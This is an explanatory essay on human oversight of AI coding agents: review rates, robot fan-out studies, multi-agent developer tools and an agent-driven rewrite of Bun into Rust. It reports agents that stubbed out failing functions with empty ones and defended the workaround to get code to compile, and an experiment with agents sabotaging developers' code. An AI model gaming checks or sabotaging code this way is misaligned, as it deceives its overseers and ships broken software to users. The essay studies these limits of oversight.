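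The figures for one group fit this explanation. The paper calls them fleet operators, presumably because they run many agents. About 50 percent of their pull requests received a human review in early 2024, before any of the pull requests showed signs of AI. That share later fell below 30 percent. In a fixed set of repositories it fell only to about 40 percent, so some of the decline came from changes in which repositories were active. Agents may have made the group's review habits worse, but many of its changes already went unreviewed.

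In this analysis, comments per thousand lines fell for every type of pull request, and the rate for human-written changes fell to that of AI-written ones. If reviewers have a fixed amount of attention, a large increase in AI-written code would leave less for everything else. A study that compared the two kinds of code only after this decline would find no difference between them and miss that both rates had fallen.

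All these studies have to guess who wrote the code. If a developer runs an agent on their own computer and commits the result under their own name, the code may look human-written. Duma and colleagues had to remove 1,044 pull requests that their dataset had wrongly labelled as human. The dataset also covers agents unevenly. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) lists 21,799 pull requests from OpenAI's Codex, about two thirds of the total, and only 459 from Claude Code, the tool that most developers at the company in the previous example used. Results for one way of working with agents may not apply to another.

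### What reviewers say about their own understanding

Review records don't show how well reviewers understood the code, but one way to find out is to ask them. LeadDev, a publication for engineering leaders, surveyed 377 engineers and managers in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom completed the questionnaire. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code review tool, sponsored the survey. Kerner (2026), in the VentureBeat article *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports that 26 percent were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

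The other 74 percent didn't necessarily fail to understand the code. Some were probably fairly confident, and the question compares AI-written code with human-written code, which reviewers may not understand fully either. The Rostock experiment also showed that such self-ratings are only a rough guide to what people can do. A more specific question is easier to interpret. Fifty-eight percent said they understood the intent of AI-generated changes but not every detail, and 11 percent said they mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. Knowing the intent may be enough for a file converter with a clear boundary, but the mistake in the library's fee rules was in a detail.

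In the same survey, 82 percent of respondents said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, a third of pull requests had no human review in April 2026, and half had only a silent approval. The company may be unusual, or people may count a quick look as a review when they answer a questionnaire. Only 18 percent of respondents said reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how a change would affect the architecture and how far a failure would spread. Bacchelli and Bird found the same problem at Microsoft in 2013, long before coding agents, so AI can't be its only cause.

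Two thirds of respondents said that pull requests had grown, and 45 percent called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit has a commercial interest in that answer, as does Sonar, whose page for its *State of Code Developer Survey 2027* advertises that 76 percent of developers can't verify AI-written code fast enough. The company records, which don't come from a vendor, show reviewers' load doubling, and this supports the general direction of these claims.

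Many organisations do not measure whether their reviews work. In the LeadDev survey, 24 percent said their organisation tracked no review metrics. Thirty percent said it tracked how much AI its developers used, measured in tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, but only 22 percent said it tracked defects that reached users. Kerner also reports on a question about who is accountable for how a change behaves in use when one agent writes it, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Forty-eight percent named the person who requested the change, and 14 percent named the person who approved it.

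## How many robots one operator can control

A reviewer with more code than they can read has to choose where to look, and so does anyone who directs several workers at once. In management writing, the span of control is the number of people one manager directs and is responsible for. Robotics researchers later asked how many robots one operator can control, and they could time the instructions and count how many robots were working.

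### Counting a manager's relationships

In 1933, the management consultant V. A. Graicunas published a calculation that still turns up in discussions of the span of control. He counted relationships instead of people. Suppose a manager at the library directs two developers, Ana and Ben. She deals with each of them, which makes two relationships. She deals with Ana differently when Ben is in the room, and with Ben differently when Ana is, which makes two more. Ana's dealings with Ben and Ben's with Ana bring the total to six. For n subordinates, the formula is:

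```text
relationships = n × (2^(n − 1) + n − 1)
```

The power of two comes from the groups. With five subordinates, the other four can form 15 groups around each person, which gives 75 group relationships. The manager's five direct relationships and the 20 among the subordinates bring the total to 100. The total is 222 with six subordinates and 24,708 with twelve. Graicunas urged managers to think carefully before adding even a fifth subordinate, because that would raise the total from 44 to 100.

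The formula counts possible relationships and shows how quickly they multiply, but it is not evidence of a limit. It gives the same weight to a daily quarrel between two colleagues and a meeting of four people that never happens. To derive a limit, someone would have to find out how many of these relationships take up a manager's time and how many a manager can handle.

The count also assumes that the subordinates interact. If six robots each search their own building and never meet, the operator has six relationships to manage instead of 222. Early formulas for controlling several robots are based on this simpler case, in which the robots are identical and work independently.

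### Deriving fan-out

People who operate several robots seldom steer them by hand. They plan the work, give instructions, watch for trouble and step in when necessary, which engineers call supervisory control. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a way to calculate how many robots one person can manage. Their calculation uses neglect time, which is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the operator takes to get the robot working well again, including time spent thinking.

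Suppose the library buys robots that carry returned books to the shelves. An employee needs one minute to give a robot its next route, and the robot then works for five minutes before it finishes or gets stuck. Each robot takes up one minute in every six, so six robots take up all of the employee's attention:

```text
fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time
        = (5 + 1) / 1
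        = 6
```

The employee spends the first minute on the first robot, the second minute on the second, and so on. After the sixth minute, the first robot has just finished its five minutes and needs a new route. With a seventh robot, at least one would always be waiting.

Neglect time depends on how much work the operator expects from the robot. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) had 40 students guide simulated robots through mazes, and measured how the robots' progress declined while the students did sums or guided a second robot. After 30 seconds without attention, robots that followed a list of waypoints still worked at about 40 percent of capacity, while those steered by joystick or directed one junction at a time were making little or no progress. An operator who accepts 40 percent can leave a waypoint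 robot alone for 30 seconds, but one who wants 60 percent has to return sooner and can therefore control fewer robots.

Some changes raise neglect time without improving performance. Olsen and Goodrich point out that an operator can ignore a slower robot for longer because it takes longer to reach the place where it gets stuck, but it also takes longer to get anywhere. A cleverer robot may not help either if its operator has to write complicated instructions, because interaction time then goes up too. The task may also limit how many robots are useful, since a third robot adds nothing if there are only two targets to reach.

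### Counting robots in motion

Neglect time was hard to measure. In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood first placed simulated robots at random points, gave them random goals and timed how long they made progress. These times were much longer than those in actual use, because operators noticed when a robot was heading for a dead end and redirected it before it stopped. Operators also gave robots short errands because they didn't trust them with long ones.

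Olsen and Wood therefore switched to activity time, the average time from an instruction until the robot stops making progress or gets its next instruction. They defined fan-out as activity time divided by interaction time. A driver has to keep steering a car while it moves, so the two times are about equal and the fan-out is one. A factory robot may stand still for a day of setup and then run for months, which gives it a very high fan-out. If the library's robots stand still while they receive their routes, their activity time is five minutes and their fan-out is five. The employee still looks after six robots, but one is always standing still.

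Interaction time was no easier to measure, because people spend most of it thinking. Olsen and Wood got around this by giving people 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and measuring the average number moving. Eight people at a time raced to touch ten targets in a maze. The researchers offered cash prizes because some participants in earlier sessions had taken their pay without trying very hard. The simple robots drove straight ahead and stopped at the first obstacle, the bouncing robots tried to get around it, and the planning robots worked out a path through the area they could sense.

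| Robot | Robots in motion, many obstacles | Fewer obstacles | Many obstacles, smaller display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.46 | 1.84 | 1.12 |
| Bouncing | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.47 |
| Planning | 5.11 | 9.09 | 3.97 |

The smaller display hurt performance because people had to scroll to see the whole maze. When Olsen and Wood tripled the speed of the simple robots in another race, fan-out fell from 2.54 to 0.89, meaning people could no longer keep even one robot moving all the time.

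To check their formula, Olsen and Wood divided activity time by fan-out. The result should have been the same for all three robots, because people controlled them all in the same way. With the large display, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. With the small one, the simple robots took noticeably more effort than the others, and they concluded that the formula was incomplete, particularly when fan-out is very low. They also counted every moving robot as productive, even if it was driving into a dead end and its operator would have to send it back.

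### Robots that have to wait

The calculation for the library assumes that each robot needs help just as the employee finishes with the one before. In practice, two robots may get stuck at once, or one may stand behind a shelf for ten minutes before anyone notices. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added this waiting time to the formula:

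```text
fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1
```

If each library robot waits an average of one minute for help, the estimate drops from 6 to 3.5 (5 / (1 + 1) + 1).

Cummings and Mitchell then measured waiting times in an experiment with 12 people, most of whom had military or flying experience. Each supervised four simulated drones on a mission against enemy air defences, in two sessions of half an hour. One session included seven events that required a change of plan, and the other included thirteen. The drones flew themselves, so people mostly adjusted routes and schedules and approved the use of weapons. They had different amounts of help:

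- Three people worked from a table of times and targets.
- Three saw the same information as a timeline.
- Three had the timeline, and the computer also pointed out busy periods and suggested how to avoid them.
- Three had a computer that armed and fired the weapons by itself unless they stopped it within 30 seconds.

Drones spent an average of 35 seconds waiting while the operator dealt with another drone, and 264 seconds waiting because the operator hadn't noticed a problem. Some operators forgot to fire at a target and left a drone circling, and others let a drone fly into a danger zone. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 percent of all waiting time in the calmer session and 72 percent in the busier one. When Cummings and Mitchell put the waiting times from the busier session into the formula, their estimates of how many drones one operator could control fell by 36 to 67 percent, depending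 on the type of help.

The people who received suggestions struggled even with four drones. They kept rearranging the schedule to remove busy periods the computer had predicted, and lost track of what the drones were doing. Following a suggestion sometimes created a new conflict elsewhere. With only three people for each type of help, the experiment can't reliably show which type is best. The finding that operators lose most time on problems they haven't noticed is more reliable, because the proportions were similar for all four types of help.

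Fan-out also assumes that an operator can work without a pause. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which people did much worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. In one, which Cummings also worked on, 42 members of the US Navy redirected 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles. With 16, they did significantly worse on three measures and were less aware of the situation. Studies of air traffic controllers show a similar decline when one person handles 17 aircraft instead of 10 or 11. At the library, four robots would keep the employee busy 67 percent of the time and five would do so 83 percent of the time, so four would be a sensible maximum even if no robot ever had to wait.

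The number of robots one operator can control depends heavily on what the operator has to do for each one. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, experienced military operators could efficiently supervise up to 15 drones when they only had to check that the drones were working properly. The researchers studied separately how many drones a person could manage when the job included the mission and the equipment on board. *Beyond Robot Fan-Out* cites examples that range from two or three operators for one robot to one operator for 12 to 16 robots. A ratio from one job is a poor guide to the ratio for another unless the operators make similar decisions.

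### Do the predictions hold?

Crandall and Cummings, in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, compared the formulas with what people achieved. In eight-minute sessions, twelve people used two, four, six or eight simulated robots to fetch objects from a maze. Before a robot could pick up an object, its operator had to find a city on a map of the United States, a task that stood in for examining a sensor image. Any robot still in the maze at the end of a session counted as lost.

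People collected more objects as their teams grew from two robots to six, but no more with eight than with six. They also lost more robots with six or eight than with two or four. Crandall and Cummings concluded that the best team had between four and six robots, depending on how much a robot was worth compared with an object. An operator might prefer six if the robots were cheap and four if they were expensive.

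They then tried to predict this result from measurements of a single team size. Olsen and Goodrich's formula gave an answer between four and six when the measurements came from teams of six or eight robots, but its estimates rose with the size of the team measured. Interaction time hardly changed with team size. The estimates rose largely because operators with two robots had time to spare and kept correcting the robots' paths, which made neglect time look short, while operators with eight let the robots run.

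The formula with waiting time gave steadier estimates, but they were too low, possibly because it counts some minutes twice. When the library employee helps one robot while another queues, that minute counts as interaction time for the first and waiting time for the second. A fourth method, which also took the quality of the robots' work into account, came closer on average but usually predicted that the best team size was only three. None of the methods reliably gave the right range. As teams grew, operators also became worse at choosing the robot that most needed their help, which a formula based on average times can't show.

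In their earlier study, Crandall and colleagues measured how 13 people worked with one robot at a time while doing other tasks, then used the results to predict how long other people would need to reach nine goals with three robots. The predictions were close in simple mazes. In complicated mazes, people whose robots needed instructions at every junction finished much sooner than predicted. They had spread the robots out, waited for a goal to appear near one of them and ignored the others. The researchers had assumed that the robots were independent, but any robot could reach any goal. This connection between the robots saved the operators work, although Graicunas counted connections between workers only as an added burden on the manager.

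Mau (2007), in *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, argues that fan-out is generally too low an estimate because its formula uses average times. She found that when times vary, as they really do, a person could manage at least as many robots as fan-out predicts, and sometimes more. The order in which the person helped the robots also mattered. Her evidence comes from mathematics and simulations in which the human is a resource to schedule, so it shows what good scheduling could achieve. But scheduling can't help with a problem nobody has noticed, and such problems accounted for most of the time that Cummings and Mitchell's operators lost.

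### When the operator misjudges the robot

The experiments with two and eight robots suggest that neglect time depends on both the robot's ability and the operator's habits. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates the two with a model that uses how long a robot can work by itself and how long the operator thinks it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit on fan-out. The more the operator's estimate differs from the robot's real ability, the further actual fan-out falls below that limit. In the study, the two most common older models overestimated fan-out, and the new model was more accurate.

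The library's robots can work alone for five minutes, and each then needs one minute of an employee's attention, so one employee can manage six. A nervous employee who returns to each robot after two minutes can manage only three, because each robot takes up one minute in every three. An overconfident employee who looks after six robots but leaves each alone for ten minutes gets only five minutes of work from each in every eleven, so on average fewer than three are carrying books at any moment. New robots that could work alone for eight minutes would help the overconfident employee immediately, but would help the nervous employee only after that employee learned to trust them.

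Perkins's dissertation, *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), reports three experiments in which the new model predicted fan-out better than the older formulas. The older formulas overestimated fan-out in Perkins's work, but the one with waiting time underestimated it in Crandall and Cummings's experiment. For a new system, it is safer to give operators more and more robots in a trial and watch when output levels off and losses rise. Olsen and Goodrich regarded that as the more realistic method, but it takes many trials.

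### Too little to do

Fan-out describes average conditions, so a team that an operator can keep working may still be unsafe. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, most of the queuing time for participants with computer suggestions came from a few long queues late in the busier session, when several difficult changes came together. An occasional long wait is harmless when a robot is carrying library books, but not when a drone is approaching a danger zone.

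The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a deeper problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including situations that nobody foresaw. The operator must take over when something unusual goes wrong, but has had little practice because the machine does the normal work. Until then, the operator has to watch a machine that hardly ever fails, which people find very hard. Bainbridge cited research suggesting that even a motivated person can't stay alert for more than about half an hour while watching a display on which little happens.

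Fan-out formulas give the highest numbers under the conditions that worried her. A robot that needs one minute of help every ten hours has a fan-out of 600. An operator with 600 of them would get a new problem every minute, each from a robot they had last dealt with ten hours earlier. If the robots failed less often than that, the operator would have long quiet periods and might stop paying attention.

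Cummings and Mitchell found that operators missed problems even when they had time to deal with them. The researchers counted a problem as unnoticed only if the operator was not busy with another task. More automation helped, but even when the computer armed and fired the weapons, waiting time reduced the estimated number of drones one operator could control by 36 percent. Each session lasted only half an hour, so the experiment can't show how attention declines over a full shift.

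Operators may also notice a decision but approve the system's proposal without checking it enough, a tendency called automation bias. Cummings and Mitchell warn that this can become a serious problem as systems gain authority, and that in an unfamiliar situation an operator may not understand enough to judge whether the system is working correctly. They did not count how many bad proposals people accepted. Kaufman and Murali came closer to measuring this in an experiment where programmers missed about half of a language model's wrong assertions.

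A system's design can make this worse. For the drone operators whose computer fired unless they stopped it within 30 seconds, doing nothing amounted to approval. As with a silent approval in code review, no one could tell from this alone whether an operator had judged the target correctly or had been looking at another drone.

### What operators know about their robots

Fan-out measures how much work a person can keep going. An operator may need to know only a robot's next destination to restart it. The formulas give the same result whether the operator finds out why a robot got stuck or sends it in another direction without knowing why. The same would be true for a developer with many coding agents.

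Whetten and colleagues came closer to testing what operators knew. They had 48 people search for hidden explosives with simulated robots, either alone or in pairs, while a "commander" sent them questions about their surroundings every 12 or 13 seconds. In the harder version, which had 14 robots, people in pairs controlled over 35 percent fewer robots each than people working alone, answered 42 percent more questions and reported less mental effort.

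The second operator added little to the work done. Pairs found only 30.5 mines on average, compared with 28 for a single person, perhaps because the remaining mines were harder to find. An employer who looked only at fan-out or the number of mines found would see a good reason to remove the second operator, but the one left would have less attention to spare for anything else. However, the questions tested awareness of the surroundings, not whether people understood why the robots behaved as they did.

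Operators can control many more robots if they command them in groups. Perkins found that the operator can then see less of what each robot is doing and has less control over it. The library employee might send 30 robots out as five groups, one to each floor, and give five instructions instead of 30. If one robot then puts children's books in the law section, the employee may see only that the group has finished its floor.

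## Developers who run several coding agents at once

A developer with several coding agents has to read code to find out what each of them has done, whereas an employee who sends 30 robots to five floors can go and look at the shelves. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers and researchers at Microsoft for *ParallelPilot* and heard that many developers started a second agent because they didn't want to wait for the first. The paper calls each agent with its own task a session. At the library, one session might change the fee rules while a second repairs the login page and a third writes tests for the catalogue.

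Eight of the 14 participants usually ran three sessions at once, and most ran between two and four. The most they had ever run at once ranged from three to eight, although one also described handing small, separate jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud. On average, they estimated that they did 45 percent of their coding with several sessions, 49 percent with one and 6 percent without AI. The invitation asked for people with extensive experience of running more than two sessions, so these figures describe enthusiasts, and it is unsurprising that three was the most common answer. Half the participants were research interns, who may not have to maintain their code over the long term.

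### Planning, waiting and reviewing

The engineer Thomas Sheridan divided the supervisory control of machines such as autopilots into five stages: planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, adapted his scheme to coding agents. They watched 19 experienced developers work with agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes, then asked each of them to draw how they had supervised the work. The result has seven stages, which might look like this for the library's fee rules:

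| Stage | What the developer might do |
|---|---|
| Plan | Write down that borrowers should not pay for closed days, and which files the agent may change |
| Monitor | Follow the agent's commands and edits as it works |
| Wait | Leave the agent alone and do something else |
| Review | Read the changes, run the tests and try out the fee page |
| Teach | Tell the agent that it forgot public holidays |
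| Manual fix | Correct a label by hand because that is quicker |
| Update assets | Add a note for future agents that all amounts are in cents |

If the developer tells the agent what to correct, the developer goes back to monitoring or waiting while the agent runs again, then reviews the new result. After a manual fix, the developer goes straight back to reviewing. This repeats until the developer is satisfied.

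Developers can run several agents because they have free time while each one works, which corresponds to neglect time in robotics. One participant used this time to plan the next task and instruct another agent. A second did other work or watched YouTube. The last stage of the new scheme replaces Sheridan's learning stage, in which supervisors reviewed a run to plan the next one better. In the new stage, developers may write the lesson into a file for the agent. This can prevent the agent from repeating a mistake, but it doesn't necessarily improve the owner's understanding of the code.

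Developers seem to put little effort into watching agents work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026) interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft. The developers rarely monitored agents in real time, perhaps because they gave them small, quick tasks. A year later, some developers on Reddit wrote about agents that ran for days without interruption, but monitoring was still a minor subject. Park and colleagues marked 1,114 relevant passages in 30 Reddit threads, of which 366 were about reviewing and only 73 about monitoring. How often developers write about monitoring may not reflect how much time they spend on it.

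Some Reddit users put most of their effort into planning so that they would have less to correct later. Planning can also help them understand the code. One user gave the agent an outline of the program to fill in, partly to make sure they knew how the codebase was designed. In Naur's terms, such an owner has part of the theory before the agent writes any code. But the agent guesses at whatever the plan leaves out. An owner who plans to exempt closed days may not have thought about the three free days. Even so, several developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done.

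### Where attention fails

The most common problem among the developers Long and colleagues interviewed was missing an agent's questions and errors. They would return to a window and find that the agent had been stuck for some time. Similarly, Cummings and Mitchell's drone operators lost most of their time to problems they hadn't noticed. The developers also forgot what they had told an agent in another window, and some agents changed the same files in conflicting ways. One developer found that resolving these conflicts took longer than doing the tasks one after another.

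These failures waste time, but the developer eventually notices them. An agent that keeps working but does the wrong thing is harder to notice, because it asks no questions and reports no errors. Long and colleagues cite an experiment by Ye and colleagues in which over 100 developers worked with coding agents that sabotaged their code. Ninety-four percent failed to detect the sabotage, and 56 percent accepted malicious code even when a monitoring system had warned them. Most failures came from minimal code review.

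Reviewing an agent's work is harder because the reviewer didn't write it. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that even changing a font size had taken quite a while, because they first had to understand the code. Developers also felt they had to reread everything after each correction, since the agent might have changed other parts. One developer still read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on knowing exactly how the code worked. Others let agents run freely on prototypes, where a misunderstanding would do less harm.

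*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 21 users of coding agents, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience. Twelve named losing their understanding of the codebase as a leading concern, and 13 named subtle bugs that pass review. The survey didn't test whether their understanding had declined. They also didn't want constant interruptions from agents. Eleven preferred an agent to check in at important milestones, and two only when something risky or unexpected happened.

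Hedwig, a coding agent informed by the survey, learns from a developer's past decisions when to ask for approval. If a developer repeatedly approves similar changes, it asks less often. In a test that simulated a cautious developer's decisions, Hedwig asked for approval on all four changes that a language model had judged to need it, and on two others. Claude Code, given the same preferences as written rules, asked on only two of the four. Hedwig also records how carefully a developer reviews changes, but a developer who approves changes without reading them might still teach it to ask less often while their understanding of the code is getting worse.

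### A control panel for coding agents

Long and colleagues built a tool called ParallelPilot to help with the problems their interviewees had described. Its planning page uses a language model to find tasks that depend on each other or would change the same file, then suggests which agent should do each task, and in what order. The tool also records and summarises each session. A dashboard shows a card for each task, and the card blinks if the agent has stopped, hit an error or asked a question.

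In August 2026, 16 people from the company tried ParallelPilot. All but one described themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced at running agents in parallel. Each person spent 20 minutes on a dating app and 20 minutes on a shopping app, using ParallelPilot for only one of them. The researchers varied which app that was and whether people worked with or without the tool first. Without it, participants could still open several GitHub Copilot sessions and ask Copilot for help with planning.

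Each app came with six tickets, or written requests for changes, such as adding a shopping cart or a way to rank possible matches. Two tickets in each app affected the same file, two others depended on each other, and one required a decision about how the product should behave. This gave participants a reason to plan before they launched agents.

| Average result | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
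|---|---|---|
| Highest number of agents at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Felt in control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Succeeded in redirecting agents (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

Participants completed 63 percent more tickets per minute with ParallelPilot than without it. Those who finished all six tickets in both halves took 12.4 minutes with the tool and 15.9 without it, so their speed rose by only about 28 percent. The larger gains must have come from people who ran out of time in at least one half, mostly the half without the tool. However, 14 of the 16 participants finished every ticket with ParallelPilot, and some of them might have completed more if there had been a seventh.

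The increase from 2.31 to 3.25 agents can't be compared directly with the fan-out figures for robots, because Olsen and Wood counted the average number of robots in motion, while Long and colleagues recorded the highest number of agents a person used at once. An owner who briefly ran a third agent would have a peak of three, even if only one was working for most of the 20 minutes.

Better planning may have helped more than the dashboard. Participants whose ratings of their planning improved most also tended to gain most in tickets completed. Improvements in monitoring were associated with feeling more efficient, but not with a significant gain in tickets. The analysis was exploratory and covered only 16 people, so the evidence is tentative. If the pattern is real, the tool increased output mainly by using a language model to divide the work sensibly.

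The gains in feeling in control and redirecting agents were small enough to be due to chance. With so few participants, the trial could have missed a modest improvement. Developers can also know that an agent needs help without knowing what to tell it. If an agent asks whether a donated book without a price should be free of late fees, a blinking card brings the owner to the right window, but the owner still needs to know the library's rules to answer.

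### Nobody had to read the code

The tasks left out much of an owner's work. Participants did not have to review code, manage pull requests or merge anything, with or without the tool. The researchers checked screen recordings and code to confirm that each ticket reported as finished matched an actual change. They did not measure how well participants checked or understood the code, a limitation they acknowledge, so a developer who completed six tickets might not have been able to explain any of the changes.

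Some participants felt that ParallelPilot made them less familiar with the code. Two said that having to work out what each agent was doing whenever they switched windows normally helped them remember it. ParallelPilot did that work for them. One described the result as "giving up my internal representation", and another said they didn't think as hard. A third tended to keep going and was less likely to inspect the work closely.

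These comments came from a few people after a short session, so they can't show how common or large the effect is. They fit Shen and Tamkin's explanation that hand-coders did better on debugging questions because they had solved more problems themselves. Bookkeeping that looks like wasted effort may be part of how developers learn what their agents have built. Researchers could test this by asking participants a few questions about the code after each 20-minute block. They could also have participants return to a session the next day, since the short blocks probably made it too easy to remember what every agent was doing.

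### Fatigue from supervising AI

A developer who can keep up with several agents for 20 minutes may not be able to do so for a whole day. One developer interviewed by Long and colleagues said that running sessions on different features soon left their brain "fried". For *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026), Bedard, Kropp and colleagues from Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the University of California, Riverside, surveyed 1,488 full-time workers at large companies in the United States about their use of AI.

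The survey asked respondents whether they had ever experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond their cognitive capacity. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14 percent of those using AI said yes. ITPro reports 18 percent for software engineering and development and 26 percent for marketing. Respondents had to identify the cause of their own fatigue, which is difficult when deadlines and poor sleep may also contribute.

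*‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that people who used up to three AI tools said their productivity had increased, while self-reported productivity fell sharply among those using four or more. Nobody measured their output. People using four or more tools may also have had more demanding jobs or badly organised employers, and a one-time survey can't separate these effects from the effect of using more tools.

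The figure of three refers to tools, not coding agents. A developer running ten sessions of Claude Code uses one tool, while someone who uses a chatbot, a translator, an image generator and a meeting transcriber uses four tools but may not supervise any agents. Axios reports that people who oversaw several agents were among those most at risk, but it doesn't say at what number of agents the risk rose.

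The results on oversight are more relevant, because workers whose use of AI required a lot of oversight reported 14 percent more mental effort, 12 percent more mental fatigue and 19 percent more information overload. Rogelberg's example of such use is reading and interpreting text written by a language model, as opposed to letting an agent complete administrative tasks. If the same is true of programming, an owner who reads the output of two agents may be more tired than one who starts ten and reads none of their output.

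### Adding reading time to fan-out

Fan-out can show how much reading changes the number of agents one owner can supervise. Suppose an agent works alone for 20 minutes, then needs five minutes of attention while its owner glances at the result and gives it another task. By Olsen and Goodrich's formula, the owner can look after five agents:

```text
fan-out = (20 + 5) / 5 = 5
```

Now suppose each run produces 600 lines of code, and the owner reads all of them at 300 lines an hour. Reading takes two hours, so each run needs 125 minutes of attention:

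```text
fan-out = (20 + 125) / 125 = 1.16
```

The owner now has time for one agent and a small part of another. Reading faster or reading less raises the number:

| Lines read per hour | All 600 lines | Half | A quarter | A tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 300 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 400 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.3 |

The rates range from the pace of Fagan's inspections to the speed at which SmartBear thought reviewers had probably stopped looking at the code. Even at that speed, an owner can't keep up with reading everything two agents write.

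The calculation can also start from three sessions, the number that most of the interviewed developers usually ran. An owner supervising three agents has only ten minutes for each run. The next instruction takes five of those minutes, which leaves five for reading. At 300 lines an hour, the owner can read 25 of the 600 lines, or about 4 percent. Reading all 600 in five minutes would require a speed of 7,200 lines an hour.

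A better dashboard hardly raises fan-out for an owner who reads all the code. If it halves the five minutes the owner spends on checking and instructing, fan-out without reading rises from 5 to 9. With full reading at 300 lines an hour, fan-out stays at about 1.2, because the owner saves only two and a half minutes out of 125. ParallelPilot's gains may therefore be much smaller for developers who have to read all their agents' code.

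Letting agents work alone for longer doesn't help much either. An agent that writes at the same pace for two hours produces 3,600 lines, which take 12 hours to read, so fan-out is still about 1.2. Producing less code per run does help. If the agent spends most of its 20 minutes searching and testing and changes only 60 lines, the owner can read them in 12 minutes and supervise two agents.

Six hundred lines every 20 minutes is a high rate to sustain. Developers at the company that He and colleagues studied changed an average of about 600 lines per working day in April 2026, which an owner could read in two hours at 300 lines an hour. So a developer may be able to run several agents for part of the day and still read all the code, if the agents are idle the rest of the day.

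However, an owner can give a coding agent its next task before they have finished reading its last result. In the formula, the agent waits until its owner has finished reading, as a robot waits for a new route. If the owner spends five minutes on instructions and reads for the 20 minutes the agent is working, they read 100 lines while it writes another 600. After seven hours, more than 8,000 lines from this one agent are unread.

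The formula also leaves out the time lost when an agent waits unnoticed, the effort of remembering what each agent was doing, and fatigue over a long day. It treats all lines as equally hard to read and agents as independent, although changes from two agents can fail when combined even if each works alone. If an agent has to rewrite everything after a failed run, fan-out stays the same, but the owner has to read twice as much for one finished task.

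The formula's main limitation is that it measures reading time, not understanding. An owner who reads every line at 300 lines an hour may still not know why the library gives three free days. An owner who reads only a tenth of the code also has to know which tenth matters, and may have only the agent's own summary as a guide.

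## One engineer and half a million lines: the rewrite of Bun

On 14 May 2026, the programmer Jarred Sumner merged a change that translated Bun, a program he had created, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Coding agents had written the change, more than a million lines, in 11 days, so he could have read only part of it. Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and people download its command-line tool more than 22 million times a month.

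Most of what follows comes from *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and makes Claude Code, the agent that did the translation, so his employer benefits from a favorable account. But the code is public, and outsiders have examined parts of it.

Sumner wanted to get rid of memory errors. In Zig, the programmer decides when a program frees memory it no longer needs. A program that frees memory too early may later use data that no longer exists, and one that never frees it gradually takes up more and more memory. Rust frees memory automatically, and its compiler rejects code that would use memory after it has been freed, except where the programmer has marked the code as `unsafe`. Sumner estimated that a rewrite by hand would have taken three engineers about a year, with no other improvements to Bun in the meantime, and says the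 team would never have done it.

### From three files to 1,448

Sumner decided to translate the whole program at once and to keep the old design, almost line for line. He talked to Claude for about three hours about how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the conversation into a porting guide. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory and recorded this in a second document, which Sumner read over.

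Sumner ran about 50 workflows, which are scripts that give agents one task after another. Typically, one agent did a task, two more looked for faults in the result, and a fourth applied the corrections. He tried this on three files before using it on all 1,448. At the busiest times, four workflows were running with 16 agents each.

When something went wrong, he changed the agents' instructions instead of repairing the code. Two minutes into the full run, agents began using commands that could erase each other's unfinished work, so he banned those commands. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, agents replaced the functions that caused errors with empty ones and wrote long comments defending the workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

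The first complete translation did not compile. Agents worked through about 16,000 compiler errors, then crashes, then failing tests. Two days after the first run on Bun's test servers, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23. By 14 May, the whole test suite passed on every platform. On one Linux system, the suite included 60,624 tests with nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner made sure the tests were really running, tried some commands himself and merged the change. The agents' work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

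Sumner had 64 agents but mostly dealt with four loops. Like the robot operators in Perkins's work, he could direct so many because he commanded them in groups, though he saw less of what each one did.

### What Sumner could have read

The time needed to read the code at 300 lines an hour depends on which lines one counts:

| Code | Lines | Hours | Eight-hour days |
|---|---|---|---|
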